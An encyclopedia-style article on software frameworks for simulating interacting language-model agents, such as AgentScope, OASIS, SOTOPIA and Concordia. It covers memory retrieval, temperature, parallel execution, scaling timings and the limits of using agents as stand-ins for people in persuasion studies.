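# Multi-agent simulation frameworks for studying interacting language-model agents

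## What a simulation of language-model agents is

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many actors, called agents, interact in a shared setting while a researcher records what happens. Economists, ecologists and sociologists have used such programs for decades. Since about 2022, researchers have also built them around large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The researcher gives each agent a background and some opinions, places the agents in a chat room, a social-media feed or a game, and tracks how views spread or harden. Software frameworks such as AgentScope provide the code that these simulations have in common.

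Some of these experiments are about AI systems, while others are about people and use agents as stand-ins. The simulation can look the same in both cases, and much of the trouble in this field comes from mistaking facts about language models for facts about people.

### How an agent works

In this newer kind of simulation, an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, with instructions and a memory, to choose what to say or do next. That language model is called the backbone model. It takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing between calls. Any continuity an agent has comes from the surrounding program, which assembles new input text for every call.

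That text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program sends each time. It describes the situation and the form an answer should take. It often also includes the persona, a description of who the agent is. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote one such paragraph for each agent in a small simulated town. One agent, John Lin, runs a pharmacy and loves to help people. He lives with his wife, who teaches at a college, and a son who studies music theory, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of John's first memories.

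From there the agent runs in a loop. The program gathers what the agent can observe in its environment, the shared part of the simulation that agents can read and change, and adds it to the agent's memory. It then selects the memories relevant to the current situation, sends them to the backbone model with a description of the agent and the situation, and prompts the model for the agent's next action. When John meets his son Eddy, the text sent to the model includes the fact that Eddy is composing a piece for a class, and the model returns a line in which John asks how the piece is coming along. The program passes the line to Eddy's agent as a new observation, and Eddy's turn of the loop begins. Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand for these steps, and Park and colleagues add that they do not imply human-like agency.

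Picking out memories needs a rule of its own, because a full record soon outgrows what a model can take in. In the simulated town every memory got a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency, importance and relevance are each scored from 0 to 1, and each had a weight of 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The backbone model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10; it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt. Retrieval can miss memories the agent needs. One agent, Tom, recalled that he meant to discuss the local election at a Valentine's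 Day party but was unsure whether there was a party. In a study of persuasion, an argument that retrieval leaves out cannot affect what the agent says next.

Two or three times per game day, the program also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from the latest 100 memories, such as that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research. It stored these conclusions as memories too. Many simulations do none of this and just include the conversation so far in the prompt.

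### Temperature

A backbone model does not produce a sentence in one go. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the program draws one token, and the process repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

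Suppose an agent must accept or reject an offer, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "accept" a probability of 70 per cent. At 0.5 that probability rises to about 84 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the agent always accepts. A hundred agents with the same prompt at temperature 0 would all give the same answer, so they provide no more information than one agent.

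Raising the temperature brings the variety of a simulated crowd a little closer to that of a real one. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory studies with language models. In one of them, the models' answers clustered on a few options while human answers spread widely, and a higher temperature narrowed the gap. But of the studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), nine checked for variety and only two found as much as among people. One of the other seven had tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2. This is unsurprising, because noise around one model's answer differs from disagreement between people who have led different lives.

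Other findings barely depend on the setting. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. The paper reports that fuller profiles make the answers more accurate, with diminishing gains, at settings of both 0 and 0.6.

### From written rules to language models

Simulations of language-model agents descend from the agent-based model, a simulation in which patterns in a group arise from the separate decisions of its members. The classic example is *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), by the economist Thomas Schelling, who scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares. A counter was content if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares were of its own kind. If not, it moved to the nearest empty square where that held. At the start, 43 counters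 were discontented, and the average share of neighbours of the same kind was 53 per cent for one kind and 46 per cent for the other. Once every counter had settled, these shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths. A mild individual preference had produced a sharply divided board, and Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the pattern of the whole.

That conclusion also applies to language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that different mechanisms can produce the same group pattern, so a model that reproduces the pattern offers only a possible explanation. For example, if the agents in a simulated feed split into two camps, this does not show that they split for the same reasons people do.

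Schelling's rule fits in a sentence, and anyone can check it with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels. Social scientists complained that such rules were too simple, since real people have memories, tell stories and hold beliefs, and that modellers made the rules up. From about 2010, when digital data was plentiful, journals began to require that models match real data, and the method became less popular. Language models make agents less simple, since an agent can read an argument and reply to it, which no short list of if-then rules can do. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models solve the problem of evidence. They argue that these models may make it worse, because nobody can trace why a large model gave a particular output, the same input can lead to different outputs, and the models tend to exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they play. The training text may also contain the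 events being simulated.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) changed one rule for one of roughly 320 agents in Schelling's model. Agents in the ordinary model judge which neighbours are like themselves by comparing labels, which takes one line of code. The modified agent called a language model instead. The system prompt described the agent as a simulated individual with a passion for blue (or red), and the language model also received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". It then had to count each neighbour as similar or different. Ordinary code still decided whether the agent was content and where it moved.

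Of the four model sizes tested beforehand, the smallest added the speaker of "The sky is beautiful" to the wrong count every time, and the next size up got stuck when it had three neighbours to classify. The two larger ones made no mistakes, and the smaller of them was fast enough for the full comparison. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the written rule and 8,917 seconds with the language model. The share of contented agents changed in the same way over time in both versions, but this is weak evidence that replacing the rule with a model does no harm. One agent among 320 accounts for only a third of a percentage point of that share, while the experiment's interval for the share was up to ten points wide. There is better evidence that the language model takes much longer to run and can make mistakes in a step where the written rule could not.

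Modellers therefore choose how much of the simulation to hand over to language models. In the simulation behind *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models make only strategic decisions, such as how to allocate investment or what to regulate, while written rules govern the market and the scoring. Studies of persuasion have less room for this compromise because they examine the messages that agents exchange.

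### Two early experiments

Two projects set the pattern for later work. One, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023, first released in 2022), put simulated participants through famous experiments on human subjects. It created a pool of 1,000 participants, each defined only by a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Huang". In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The largest model tested on this game accepted and refused offers at close to human rates, while the size of the offer hardly affected the smaller models' decisions. The paper also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, where an experimenter tells the participant to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks (in the original, an actor played the victim). Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to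 the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The original sample was so small that chance alone could explain the difference. Because the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's work, the team also wrote a new scenario of the same type.

In their last experiment, by contrast, most participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly the right figure when asked for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful. So a better model can imitate people less accurately, and a model that reproduces one kind of human behaviour may not reproduce another.

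The other project was a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, where 25 agents lived through two simulated days. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents knew about the party, and 5 of the 12 she had reached came. Three of the absentees said they had other commitments, and the other four had expressed interest but made no plan to go. A hundred human judges found the full system's interview answers more believable than answers from versions with parts of the memory removed and answers that paid workers wrote in character.

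Believability is a modest standard, however. The simulated town was not compared with a real one, and a believable character may still be a poor predictor of what any real person would do. The agents were also too polite and cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her character, and when asked later she said she was very interested in literature. An agent this agreeable will seem persuaded by almost anyone. Size has since become less of an obstacle, and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) discusses simulations on that scale.

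### Agents as the subject and agents as stand-ins

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations, separates experiments that test whether language models show some social behaviour from experiments that use the models as proxies to learn what produces a behaviour in humans. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) is of the first kind. It measures how the chance that an agent adopts an opinion depends on how many others already hold it. For the two models rechecked at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the curves nearly coincide. Such a result needs no human comparison, because if agents built on these models conform, that matters wherever they work in groups.

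Persuasion shows how easily the two aims can be confused. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any deliberate effort to move what someone believes, feels or does towards a chosen end. The persuader is the person or agent who makes the attempt, and the persuadee is the one they try to persuade. For example, a simulation might concern a city's plan to charge cars for entering the centre. The persuader is an agent instructed to win support for the charge. The persuadee is an agent whose persona describes a 52-year-old furniture shop owner who opposes it. Before they talk, the shop owner answers a belief probe (a fixed question that measures current opinion) and rates support for the charge at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuader argues that emptier streets mean faster deliveries. The shop owner objects that customers collect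 their tables by car. The persuader proposes an exemption for collections, and the shop owner concedes the point and answers 55 when the probe is repeated.

This transcript is direct evidence that an agent with this backbone model, persona and prompt raised its stated support after these arguments. Repeated runs would show how often that happens, and runs that replace the arguments with idle chat would show how much of the rise the arguments caused.

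The same transcript is at most a hint that real shop owners would change their minds if the city offered an exemption. The agent may have conceded because its backbone model tends to agree with whoever is talking, or because the model favoured such charges all along and the persona's opposition weakened after a few messages. A real shop owner might have walked away after the first message. To rule these out, somebody has to put the same arguments to actual shop owners and see whether their opinions move by a similar amount, and whether the exemption is what moves them. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which a simulation failed this kind of check. Simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would markedly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants who talked to one behaved no differently from those who talked to a chatbot without personalisation.

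### Why researchers simulate the persuadee

A simulated persuadee is an agent that takes the place of the person being persuaded. One advantage is that it can save time and money. Human participants expect pay and take weeks to recruit, whereas a program can try thousands of variants of a message overnight. Aher and colleagues ran their ultimatum game with 10,000 pairs of names and eleven different offers, far more than a laboratory would attempt with people. But the savings depend on the design. Simulating two days in the town of 25 agents took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model calls.

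Repeatability matters as much as price. A person cannot unhear an argument, so a researcher comparing two arguments needs two groups of people and has to hope they are alike. With an agent, the researcher can wipe the memory, change one word and start again from the same point. However, Blando and colleagues repeated every preliminary check at temperature 0, because the output can still vary from run to run.

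Experiments on persuasion can also harm their participants. Milgram's procedure deceived his participants and put them under severe stress. An experiment on what to say to a suicidal person, an example that Aher and colleagues give, would lead to deaths when it tried the wrong words. Measuring how well a deceitful argument works on lonely or anxious people means deceiving them. Noels and colleagues describe a study that instead tested unethical persuasion on agents written to have specific psychological vulnerabilities.

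All of this assumes that the agents respond to persuasion, and resist it, as people would. Park and colleagues held that generative agents should never replace real human input in studies, and recommended them for early drafts of a design and for theories that are risky to test on people. For the risky theories, there will be no human data to check the agents against, because collecting it would carry the risk that the agents are used to avoid. A researcher can compare agents with people on harmless topics, but must then assume that the agreement holds for harmful ones.

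## How AgentScope runs a simulation

The conversation between the persuader and the shop owner needs only a short loop of code that passes each agent's message to the other. A study needs more code when it runs a thousand such conversations, puts twenty agents in one room, or loses one model call in fifty to a network error. AgentScope is an open-source Python framework that handles these cases. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba released it in 2024 and extended it that July for very large simulations. They rewrote it in 2025 and again in 2026, and most of what follows about large simulations applies only to the 2024 version.

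### Messages, agents and pipelines

*AgentScope* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a platform built around the exchange of messages. A message contains the sender's name, the text and, optionally, a link to an image or another file. The program adds the time and a unique identifier to each message, so a saved run shows who wrote what and when.

An agent has two basic functions. The reply function takes a message and returns a new one, usually after calling the backbone model. The observe function takes a message and returns nothing. If a customer is in the shop while the persuader talks to the owner, the customer's agent observes the argument without answering. The argument enters the agent's memory and can affect what it says later.

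A pipeline is a ready-made pattern for passing messages between agents. In a sequential pipeline, each agent receives the output of the one before it. Other pipelines branch or loop, so a researcher can have the persuader and the shop owner alternate until they have exchanged ten messages. A message hub works like a group chat, passing each participant's messages to all the others. AgentScope's documentation lists the equivalent steps for three agents: the first replies, the second and third observe that reply, the second replies, and the first and third observe it. The researcher can open the chat with an announcement and add or remove participants midway.

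The pattern determines which agents receive which messages. If four residents discuss the city's charge in a sequential pipeline, the fourth receives only the third one's message and may never learn what the first one said. In a hub, the fourth has read all three before speaking. If the backbone model tends to agree with earlier speakers, the hub gives it more messages to agree with. Two studies with identical personas and models could therefore reach different results because one used a pipeline and the other a hub.

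The platform also came with built-in agents. The simplest is a dialogue agent whose role depends entirely on its system prompt, which is enough for both the persuader and the shop owner. A variant replies in a fixed, structured format, which suits a belief probe because the program has to find the number in the answer. A user agent passes on what a human types, so a real person can take part in the simulation. Others use tools, write and run code, or produce images.

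Much of the remaining code handles failures, because one bad response can affect every agent that receives it. If a model service times out, the program tries again. If an answer lacks a closing bracket, rule-based code repairs it without calling the model again. For harder cases, the researcher supplies a function that reads the answer, another that handles bad answers, and a maximum number of attempts. The program can only log an expired access key, which a person must fix. Retries can hide results in an experiment. If the shop owner's agent declines to give a number in response to a belief probe, and the program repeats the probe until it gets one, the data will no longer show that the agent declined, so the log should also include the discarded answers.

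### Running agents at the same time

A program that handles agents one after another spends nearly all its time waiting for the language model to respond. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) reduced this waiting in *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope* by using the actor model, a mathematical description of concurrent computing that Gul Agha set out in a 1985 thesis. An actor receives messages and works independently of other actors. In AgentScope, every agent is an actor and starts as soon as the messages it depends on have arrived.

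The paper's example has four agents. B and C both need a message from A, and D needs one from C. A runs first, then B and C run at the same time. D starts when C finishes, even if B is still running. If each agent takes ten seconds, the whole run takes 30 seconds, compared with 40 if the agents ran one at a time. Adding computers would not reduce the time further, because C must wait for A, and D must wait for C.

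A persuasive conversation is a chain of this kind because each message responds to the one before it. Ten messages at five seconds each take 50 seconds on any number of machines. But separate conversations do not depend on each other, so a thousand of them, which would take almost 14 hours in sequence, could finish in about 50 seconds if the hardware could serve them all at once. Pan and colleagues rely on this pattern, as they expect most interaction in a simulation to happen within small, isolated groups. Parallel execution gives almost no speedup when fifty agents speak in turn in a single hub.

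Writing a program that runs on several machines usually takes special skills, because the programmer must decide where each part runs and when it should wait. With AgentScope, the researcher writes an ordinary script, as if all the agents ran in one place, and adds the function `to_dist` where the script creates them. This function moves each agent to a chosen machine and leaves a proxy in the script. The rest of the script can use the proxy as if it were the agent, and the proxy forwards every message to the real agent.

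A proxy saves time by returning a placeholder immediately, so the script can move to the next line without waiting for the agent's answer. The placeholder is a message with no content that records where to fetch the content later. In the example with four agents, the script calls A's proxy and gets a placeholder. It passes this to B and C, gets two more placeholders, and passes the one from C to D. All this can happen before A has produced any text. B and C, each on its own machine, find A's placeholder in their input, request the text from A and wait for it. The script keeps running until it reaches a line that prints B's message, where it has to wait for the real text.

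The researcher does not have to specify in advance which agents depend on which, because the dependencies emerge as the script runs. This suits language models, whose output often determines what happens next. But when the next step depends on an agent's output, the script has to wait for it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a host agent chooses which of two agents speaks next, and the script cannot continue until the host's answer replaces a placeholder.

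Persuasion experiments often contain such a decision, such as ending a conversation once the shop owner's support for the charge reaches 70. The script then has to read the belief probe after every round, and if it runs the conversations one by one, the second can't begin until the first ends. Using a fixed number of rounds or running each conversation as a separate program avoids this problem.

AgentScope can run each agent in its own process (a running program with its own memory) or put many agents in one process. Separate processes suit agents that do heavy computation themselves, because standard Python's global interpreter lock lets only one thread (a strand of work within a process) execute Python code at a time. Agents that mostly wait for a remote model, as agents in a persuasion study nearly always do, can share one process and its processor time. Pan and colleagues contrast this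 with Ray, a general framework for distributed computing, which starts a new process for every actor and so wastes resources when there are very many actors. Agents in one process also share global variables, so careless code could let one persuadee's data reach another.

### An environment that is itself an agent

In AgentScope, the environment is a special type of agent. It stores the shared variables, and the other agents read or change them by sending it requests. In a chat room, these variables are the participants and the conversation so far, and in a maze, they are the positions of agents and objects. The researcher writes the functions that read or change the variables.

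The researcher can attach a listener to such a function, which is code that sends agents a message when some condition holds. In a chat room, for example, a listener can notify an agent whenever somebody mentions it. In a simulation of the city's charge, the environment might count the residents in favour, and a listener could message everyone when the count passes half. Running the simulation with and without the listener would show whether news of a majority sways the remaining residents.

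Environments can also be nested. For example, each neighbourhood might have a board that only its residents read, inside a city-wide environment that carries news between neighbourhoods. Pan and colleagues used this structure in a game between three groups. The members of each group shared an environment, and every group learned the others' results after each round.

When thousands of agents write to one environment at once, their requests arrive in an order that depends on network delays and on how quickly the model answers each agent. The actor model does not fix that order. Two runs with the same prompts at temperature 0 could therefore diverge because an agent read the board before a post appeared in one run and after it appeared in the other. Running the simulation in rounds avoids most of this, because agents don't see each other's new messages until the environment releases them all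 at the end of the round. This is less realistic, since people on social media do not post in rounds.

The 2024 extension includes a module called Agent-Manager for keeping track of agents on several machines. The researcher starts a server program on each machine, which creates, monitors and stops the agents there. A web page shows each server's address, status, computing resources in use and agents. The servers keep running between simulations, so the researcher does not have to set up the machines again for a new experiment. The extension can also generate background stories for a whole population from a few specified proportions.

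### The scaling tests

Pan and colleagues timed AgentScope on a guessing game in which every agent picks a number from 0 to 100. The game is about the easiest possible test of a parallel system, because agents don't need each other's answers within a round and a million of them can run at once.

The experiments ran on up to four machines, each with eight A100 graphics processors (the chips that run the language model), a 64-core central processor and a terabyte of memory. The agents used two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each machine held eight copies of the small model or two of the large one. One prompt had the agent reply with only a number, while another had it think step by step first. Every agent called the model twice per round, first to produce an answer and then to extract the number from it.

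In a separate test, the researchers replaced each agent's language model call with a dummy call that waited one second and returned a random number. This shows how much time the framework itself needs.

| Call each agent makes | How the agents run | Time for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, number only | AgentScope, 4 machines | 12 minutes |
| Llama3-8B, step-by-step reasoning | AgentScope, 4 machines | 85 minutes |
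| Llama3-70B, step-by-step reasoning | AgentScope, 4 machines | about 10.6 hours |
| One-second dummy call | AgentScope | 40 seconds |
| One-second dummy call | Asynchronous Python | 8.6 hours |
| One-second dummy call | One after another | about 12 days |

The last row is calculated by adding up a million one-second waits, which comes to 11.6 days. To finish in 40 seconds, AgentScope must have had an average of at least 25,000 agents waiting at the same time.

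The comparison with asynchronous Python is less clear. In this style of programming, a process does other work while it waits for a call to return. Pan and colleagues point to the global interpreter lock as its weakness, but an agent that is only waiting executes no Python code, so the lock should hardly slow it down. A million agents in 8.6 hours is about 32 per second, which is the rate one would expect if the program never had more than 32 calls open at once. Python's standard pool of worker threads has a default maximum of 32. The result may therefore reflect, at least in part, a default setting that a programmer could raise. This doubt does not apply to the gap between 40 seconds and 12 days.

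With a real model, the framework's own 40 seconds make up only about 6 per cent of the fastest run and 0.1 per cent of the slowest. Any number of agents can wait out a dummy call's one-second delay at the same time, but real calls compete for the graphics processors. For a single round, two million calls in 12 minutes come to roughly 2,800 per second, or nearly 90 for each of the 32 copies of the small model. Once every copy is working at its limit, starting more agents just makes the queue longer, and only more chips, a smaller model or less text will speed up the run.

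Generating less text shortens a run, but not proportionally. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more than 150 times as long on average, but the run took only about seven times as long. Reading the prompt probably takes about the same time however long the answer is, and every agent still made its second call. Adding machines reduced the time almost in proportion to their number. With the large model and step-by-step reasoning, 10,000 agents needed 22 minutes on one machine and 5.6 minutes on four. With 10,000 agents on each machine, the time barely changed between one machine and four.

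Conversations would run more slowly than the game because each message has to wait for the one before it, and the model has more text to read every turn. If each message is 100 tokens long and the prompt includes the whole conversation so far, the tenth call includes 900 tokens of earlier messages. The timings also date from 2024. Newer chips would shorten them, but today's models often reason at length before answering, which could lengthen them.

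Pan and colleagues want large populations because small ones may misrepresent the complexity of the real world. This makes sense if the agents differ from each other or if the pattern of contacts matters, as it does when a rumour spreads through a city. It makes less sense for a million agents with the same prompt. A thousand answers are enough to estimate the model's average to within about 3 per cent of their standard deviation, and the other 999,000 don't bring that average any closer to what people would answer.

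### What remains in the current version

AgentScope 1.0 (August 2025) shifted towards assistants that complete tasks with tools. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the ReAct design, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a web search until it has an answer. This version's built-in agents compile research reports, operate a web browser, or plan a large task and create helpers for its parts.

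Version 1.0 kept most of what a small simulation needs, including the pipelines, the message hub and agents' ability to reply and observe. AgentScope's *Pipeline* page lists a fan-out pipeline, which gives several agents the same input, such as a leaflet sent to 200 residents. Some model services do not accept a conversation with several named speakers, so another component writes the history, including the names, into the prompt. Version 1.0 could also save an agent's complete state and load it again, so a researcher could try several messages on the same shop owner, reloading the saved state before each one.

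This version ran agents in parallel with asynchronous Python, the approach that took 8.6 hours in the 2024 test. Its speed would matter little for most persuasion studies. Even at 32 calls per second, a thousand conversations of ten messages take only about five minutes, and a real model will often handle fewer calls per second.

Version 2.0 came out on 25 May 2026, according to AgentScope's *Release Notes* (2026), and is designed for commercial services with many users. It checks whether an agent has permission to use a tool, runs code in isolated workspaces and keeps customers' sessions separate. Since June 2026 it has also supported teams, in which a leader agent creates and coordinates worker agents. This suits a job that one agent can divide up better than it suits a study of opinion change, where nobody is in charge and the participants are supposed to disagree. The additions in version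 2.0.7, released on 24 August 2026, are also meant for commercial services. They include a console for trying out an agent and a connection to the workplace chat app DingTalk.

The features for large simulations are not part of this design. Neither AgentScope's README of June 2026 nor its change log for version 2.0 mentions `to_dist`, the environment with its listeners, or Agent-Manager. The README also doesn't list the message hub or the pipelines. The documentation for version 2.0.4 advertises distributed deployment, but as part of running a service for many users rather than as a way to spread a simulated population over several machines.

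A researcher starting a persuasion study today can install the current version with `pip install agentscope`, which requires Python 3.11 or later. The project recommends version 2.0. Version 2 has no hub, but this matters little for a conversation between two agents. Version 1 is more convenient for group discussions because its hub and pipelines are ready to use, and `pip install "agentscope<2"` keeps the installation below version 2. Either way, the researcher should record the exact version number, because code for version 1 will not run unchanged on version 2, which replaced the agent class, the way to call an agent and the way to save its state.

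Some features of AgentScope 2.0 can spoil an experiment. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the program compresses the earlier part into a summary, so a persuadee may be responding to a summary of an argument instead of the full text. An operator can also set a fallback model for when the main one is unavailable, which would change the backbone model in the middle of a run. Before version 2.0.3, a bug let agents share default settings, so a change to one agent could affect another. A careful experimenter would use version 2.0.3 or later, set no fallback model, keep conversations short enough to avoid compression, and give the persuadee none of the file and command-line tools in the README's example.

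Researchers need the 2024 code only if they want to repeat the runs with a million agents or use `to_dist` and the environments with listeners. Pan and colleagues published their code as an example in the AgentScope repository, and AgentScope's early changelogs still mention a basic example of distributed agents. This code needs an AgentScope release below version 1, in a Python installation separate from any newer release. Researchers will also have to connect it to current models, because nearly all of them came out after the code was written.

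## Other frameworks and the social experiments run on them

AgentScope passes messages between agents and leaves most of the setting to the researcher. Several other frameworks supply a ready-made world, such as a social network, a private conversation or a city. In a study of persuasion, the choice of world affects how influence reaches the persuadee. On a social network, the shop owner who opposes the city's charge on cars reads what the feed shows and may never see the persuader's post. In a private conversation, the owner has to reply. In a simulated city, the owner might change sides because trade picks up, without hearing any argument.

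### A social network with a feed

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator that imitates X or Reddit. Its environment server is a database of users, posts, comments, follow links and past actions. A recommendation system picks the posts each agent sees. The agent module sends the language model those posts, the agent's self-description and its memory, and the model returns an action and a written reason for it. A time engine determines which agents are active, and a fifth component distributes the model calls across GPUs.

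Each time step represents three minutes. Every agent has a separate probability of being active in each hour of the day, which the researcher can set by hand or estimate from a real user's past activity. An active agent chooses from 21 actions, including posting, commenting, reposting, disliking, following, muting and doing nothing. The researcher can shorten this list.

On the simulated X, some posts come from accounts the agent follows, with the most liked first. Others come from strangers. To choose these, the program compares numerical representations of each post and of the agent's profile and recent activity, and favours newer posts and authors with many followers. The researcher sets how many posts come from each source. The simulated Reddit ranks posts by a "hot score" based on a formula that Reddit made public:

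$$h = \log_{10}\max(|u-d|,\,1) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds, and $t_0$ is a fixed moment in December 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 10 more upvotes than downvotes ranks equally with one that is 12.5 hours older and has 100 more upvotes than downvotes. Whether $u - d$ is positive or negative matters far more than its size. For a post from late 2024, the time term is about 13,000, while a margin of a million votes adds only 6. A single vote therefore moves a new post's score from 0 to about 13,000 or minus 13,000.

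Yang and colleagues tested herding with 116,932 real Reddit comments and 3,600 generated users. Some comments started with one like, some with one dislike and some with neither, as in an earlier experiment on people. After 40 time steps, the comments with a starting like had scores close to those in the human experiment. Those with a starting dislike ended well below the human scores, because agents added more dislikes or gave fewer likes, whereas people had tended to push such comments back up. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow the herd more than people do. But if the hot score ranked these comments, a starting dislike would also have sent them to the bottom of the feed, where few agents would see them. That could explain the lack of likes, though not the extra dislikes. Showing the comments in random order would separate the effect of ranking from that of herding.

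Another experiment simulated the spread of 198 real posts, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter rumours. The agents received the real users' profiles, follow links, earlier posts and active hours. The simulated curves differed from the real ones by about 30 per cent on a standard measure of error. On average, the posts reached about as many users as in reality, but through shorter chains of reposts. Yang and colleagues attribute the shorter chains to their simplified recommendation system and the lack of detail in the user profiles. Posts spread much less without the recommendation system, and the match got worse when all agents were equally active at every hour. So part of the match came from the feed and the activity hours copied from real users, rather than from the language model's choices.

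In the polarisation experiment, 196 agents discussed whether a writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel or carry on with ordinary ones. Their prompts gave them cautious initial views. Every ten steps they answered a questionnaire, and another language model judged whether their advice had become more cautious than at the start. The advice did become more cautious, especially when the agents ran on a model whose safety training had been removed. That model used phrases such as "always better", and the judge may partly have been reacting to this emphatic wording. A run in which the agents answered the same questionnaires without reading each other's posts would show how much of the drift came from the discussion.

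The largest run had a million ordinary agents and 196 core accounts with many followers. It lasted 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors. One core account posted four true news stories and a false version of each. In all four cases, more of the agents' later posts resembled the false version than the true one. However, about 55 per cent of the ordinary agents would never have acted, because each had only a 1 per cent chance of being active in each step.

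OASIS is well suited to studying feeds, reposts and followers. It is a poor choice for simulating a single long conversation, because most of its features would go unused.

### Private goals and a game master

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) simulates scenes between two characters who want different things. Each agent gets a character, a description of the scene and a goal hidden from the other agent. In one scene, a seller lists an antique chair for 100 dollars and wants to get 90, but the buyer wants to pay 80, so no price satisfies both. The agents' relationship determines what they know about each other's characters. Friends, relatives and partners see everything except secrets, acquaintances see a few facts such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing. The agents take turns to speak, gesture, act or do nothing, and the scene ends after 20 turns or when one of them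 leaves. Researchers can change the characters, goals, relationships and models, or have a person play one of the parts.

A judge, either human or a language model, then scores each agent on seven criteria: reaching its goal, believability, learning something new, keeping secrets, preserving the relationship, following social rules and gaining money. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 combinations of scene and characters with every pairing of four models. On a harder subset, GPT-4, the best of the four, reached its goals significantly less often than people did, though this 2023 result does not describe current models. The design is still useful, but the goal score is a weak measure of persuasion. In an example from *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Sam has to convince Mia to join a trip. If Mia agrees just to end the conversation, Sam may score as well as if he had convinced her. A belief probe that Mia answers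 in private before and after the conversation would help distinguish these cases.

Some experiments must allow actions that nobody can list beforehand. At a public meeting about the charge, the shop owner might demand a vote, walk out or produce a petition. Concordia, a library from Google DeepMind, handles such actions with a game master, a program modelled on the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. An agent writes what it tries to do, and the game master determines what happens and what each agent observes. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) gives an example in which one component of the game master tracks everyone's location but shows each agent only its own.

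*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which builds both agents and game masters from interchangeable components, such as a memory or a planning step. The researcher can write some components in ordinary code and leave others to a language model. In the public meeting example, code could count the votes while the model generates the consequences of someone unplugging the microphone.

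Concordia was also the platform for a 2024 contest. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers considering a strike, villages forming an alliance, and contestants on a reality show. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so only the surrounding code differed. Copies of the submitted agent formed the majority in some tests, while in others the agent was in the minority among players it had not encountered before.

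The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that the organisers had predicted would require persuasion. The best agents also differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their code too closely to those. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger model would do.

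Concordia's flexibility is a drawback in persuasion studies. If the persuader's agent writes that its moving speech wins the owner over, a loosely instructed game master may declare the owner convinced. The researcher would then be measuring how the game master rates the speech. It is safer to have the game master pass the speech on and let the owner's agent respond.

### Cities and branching histories

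AgentSociety is for studying policies and events that change people's lives as well as their opinions. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulate large populations whose members interact with each other and their surroundings. Later work puts the scale at 10,000 agents in a realistic city. According to AgentSociety's documentation, researchers can interview and survey agents, control the messages they exchange and extract measurements automatically. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists case studies on inflammatory messages, polarisation, a universal basic income and hurricanes, and an online demonstration recreates behaviour during Hurricane Dorian.

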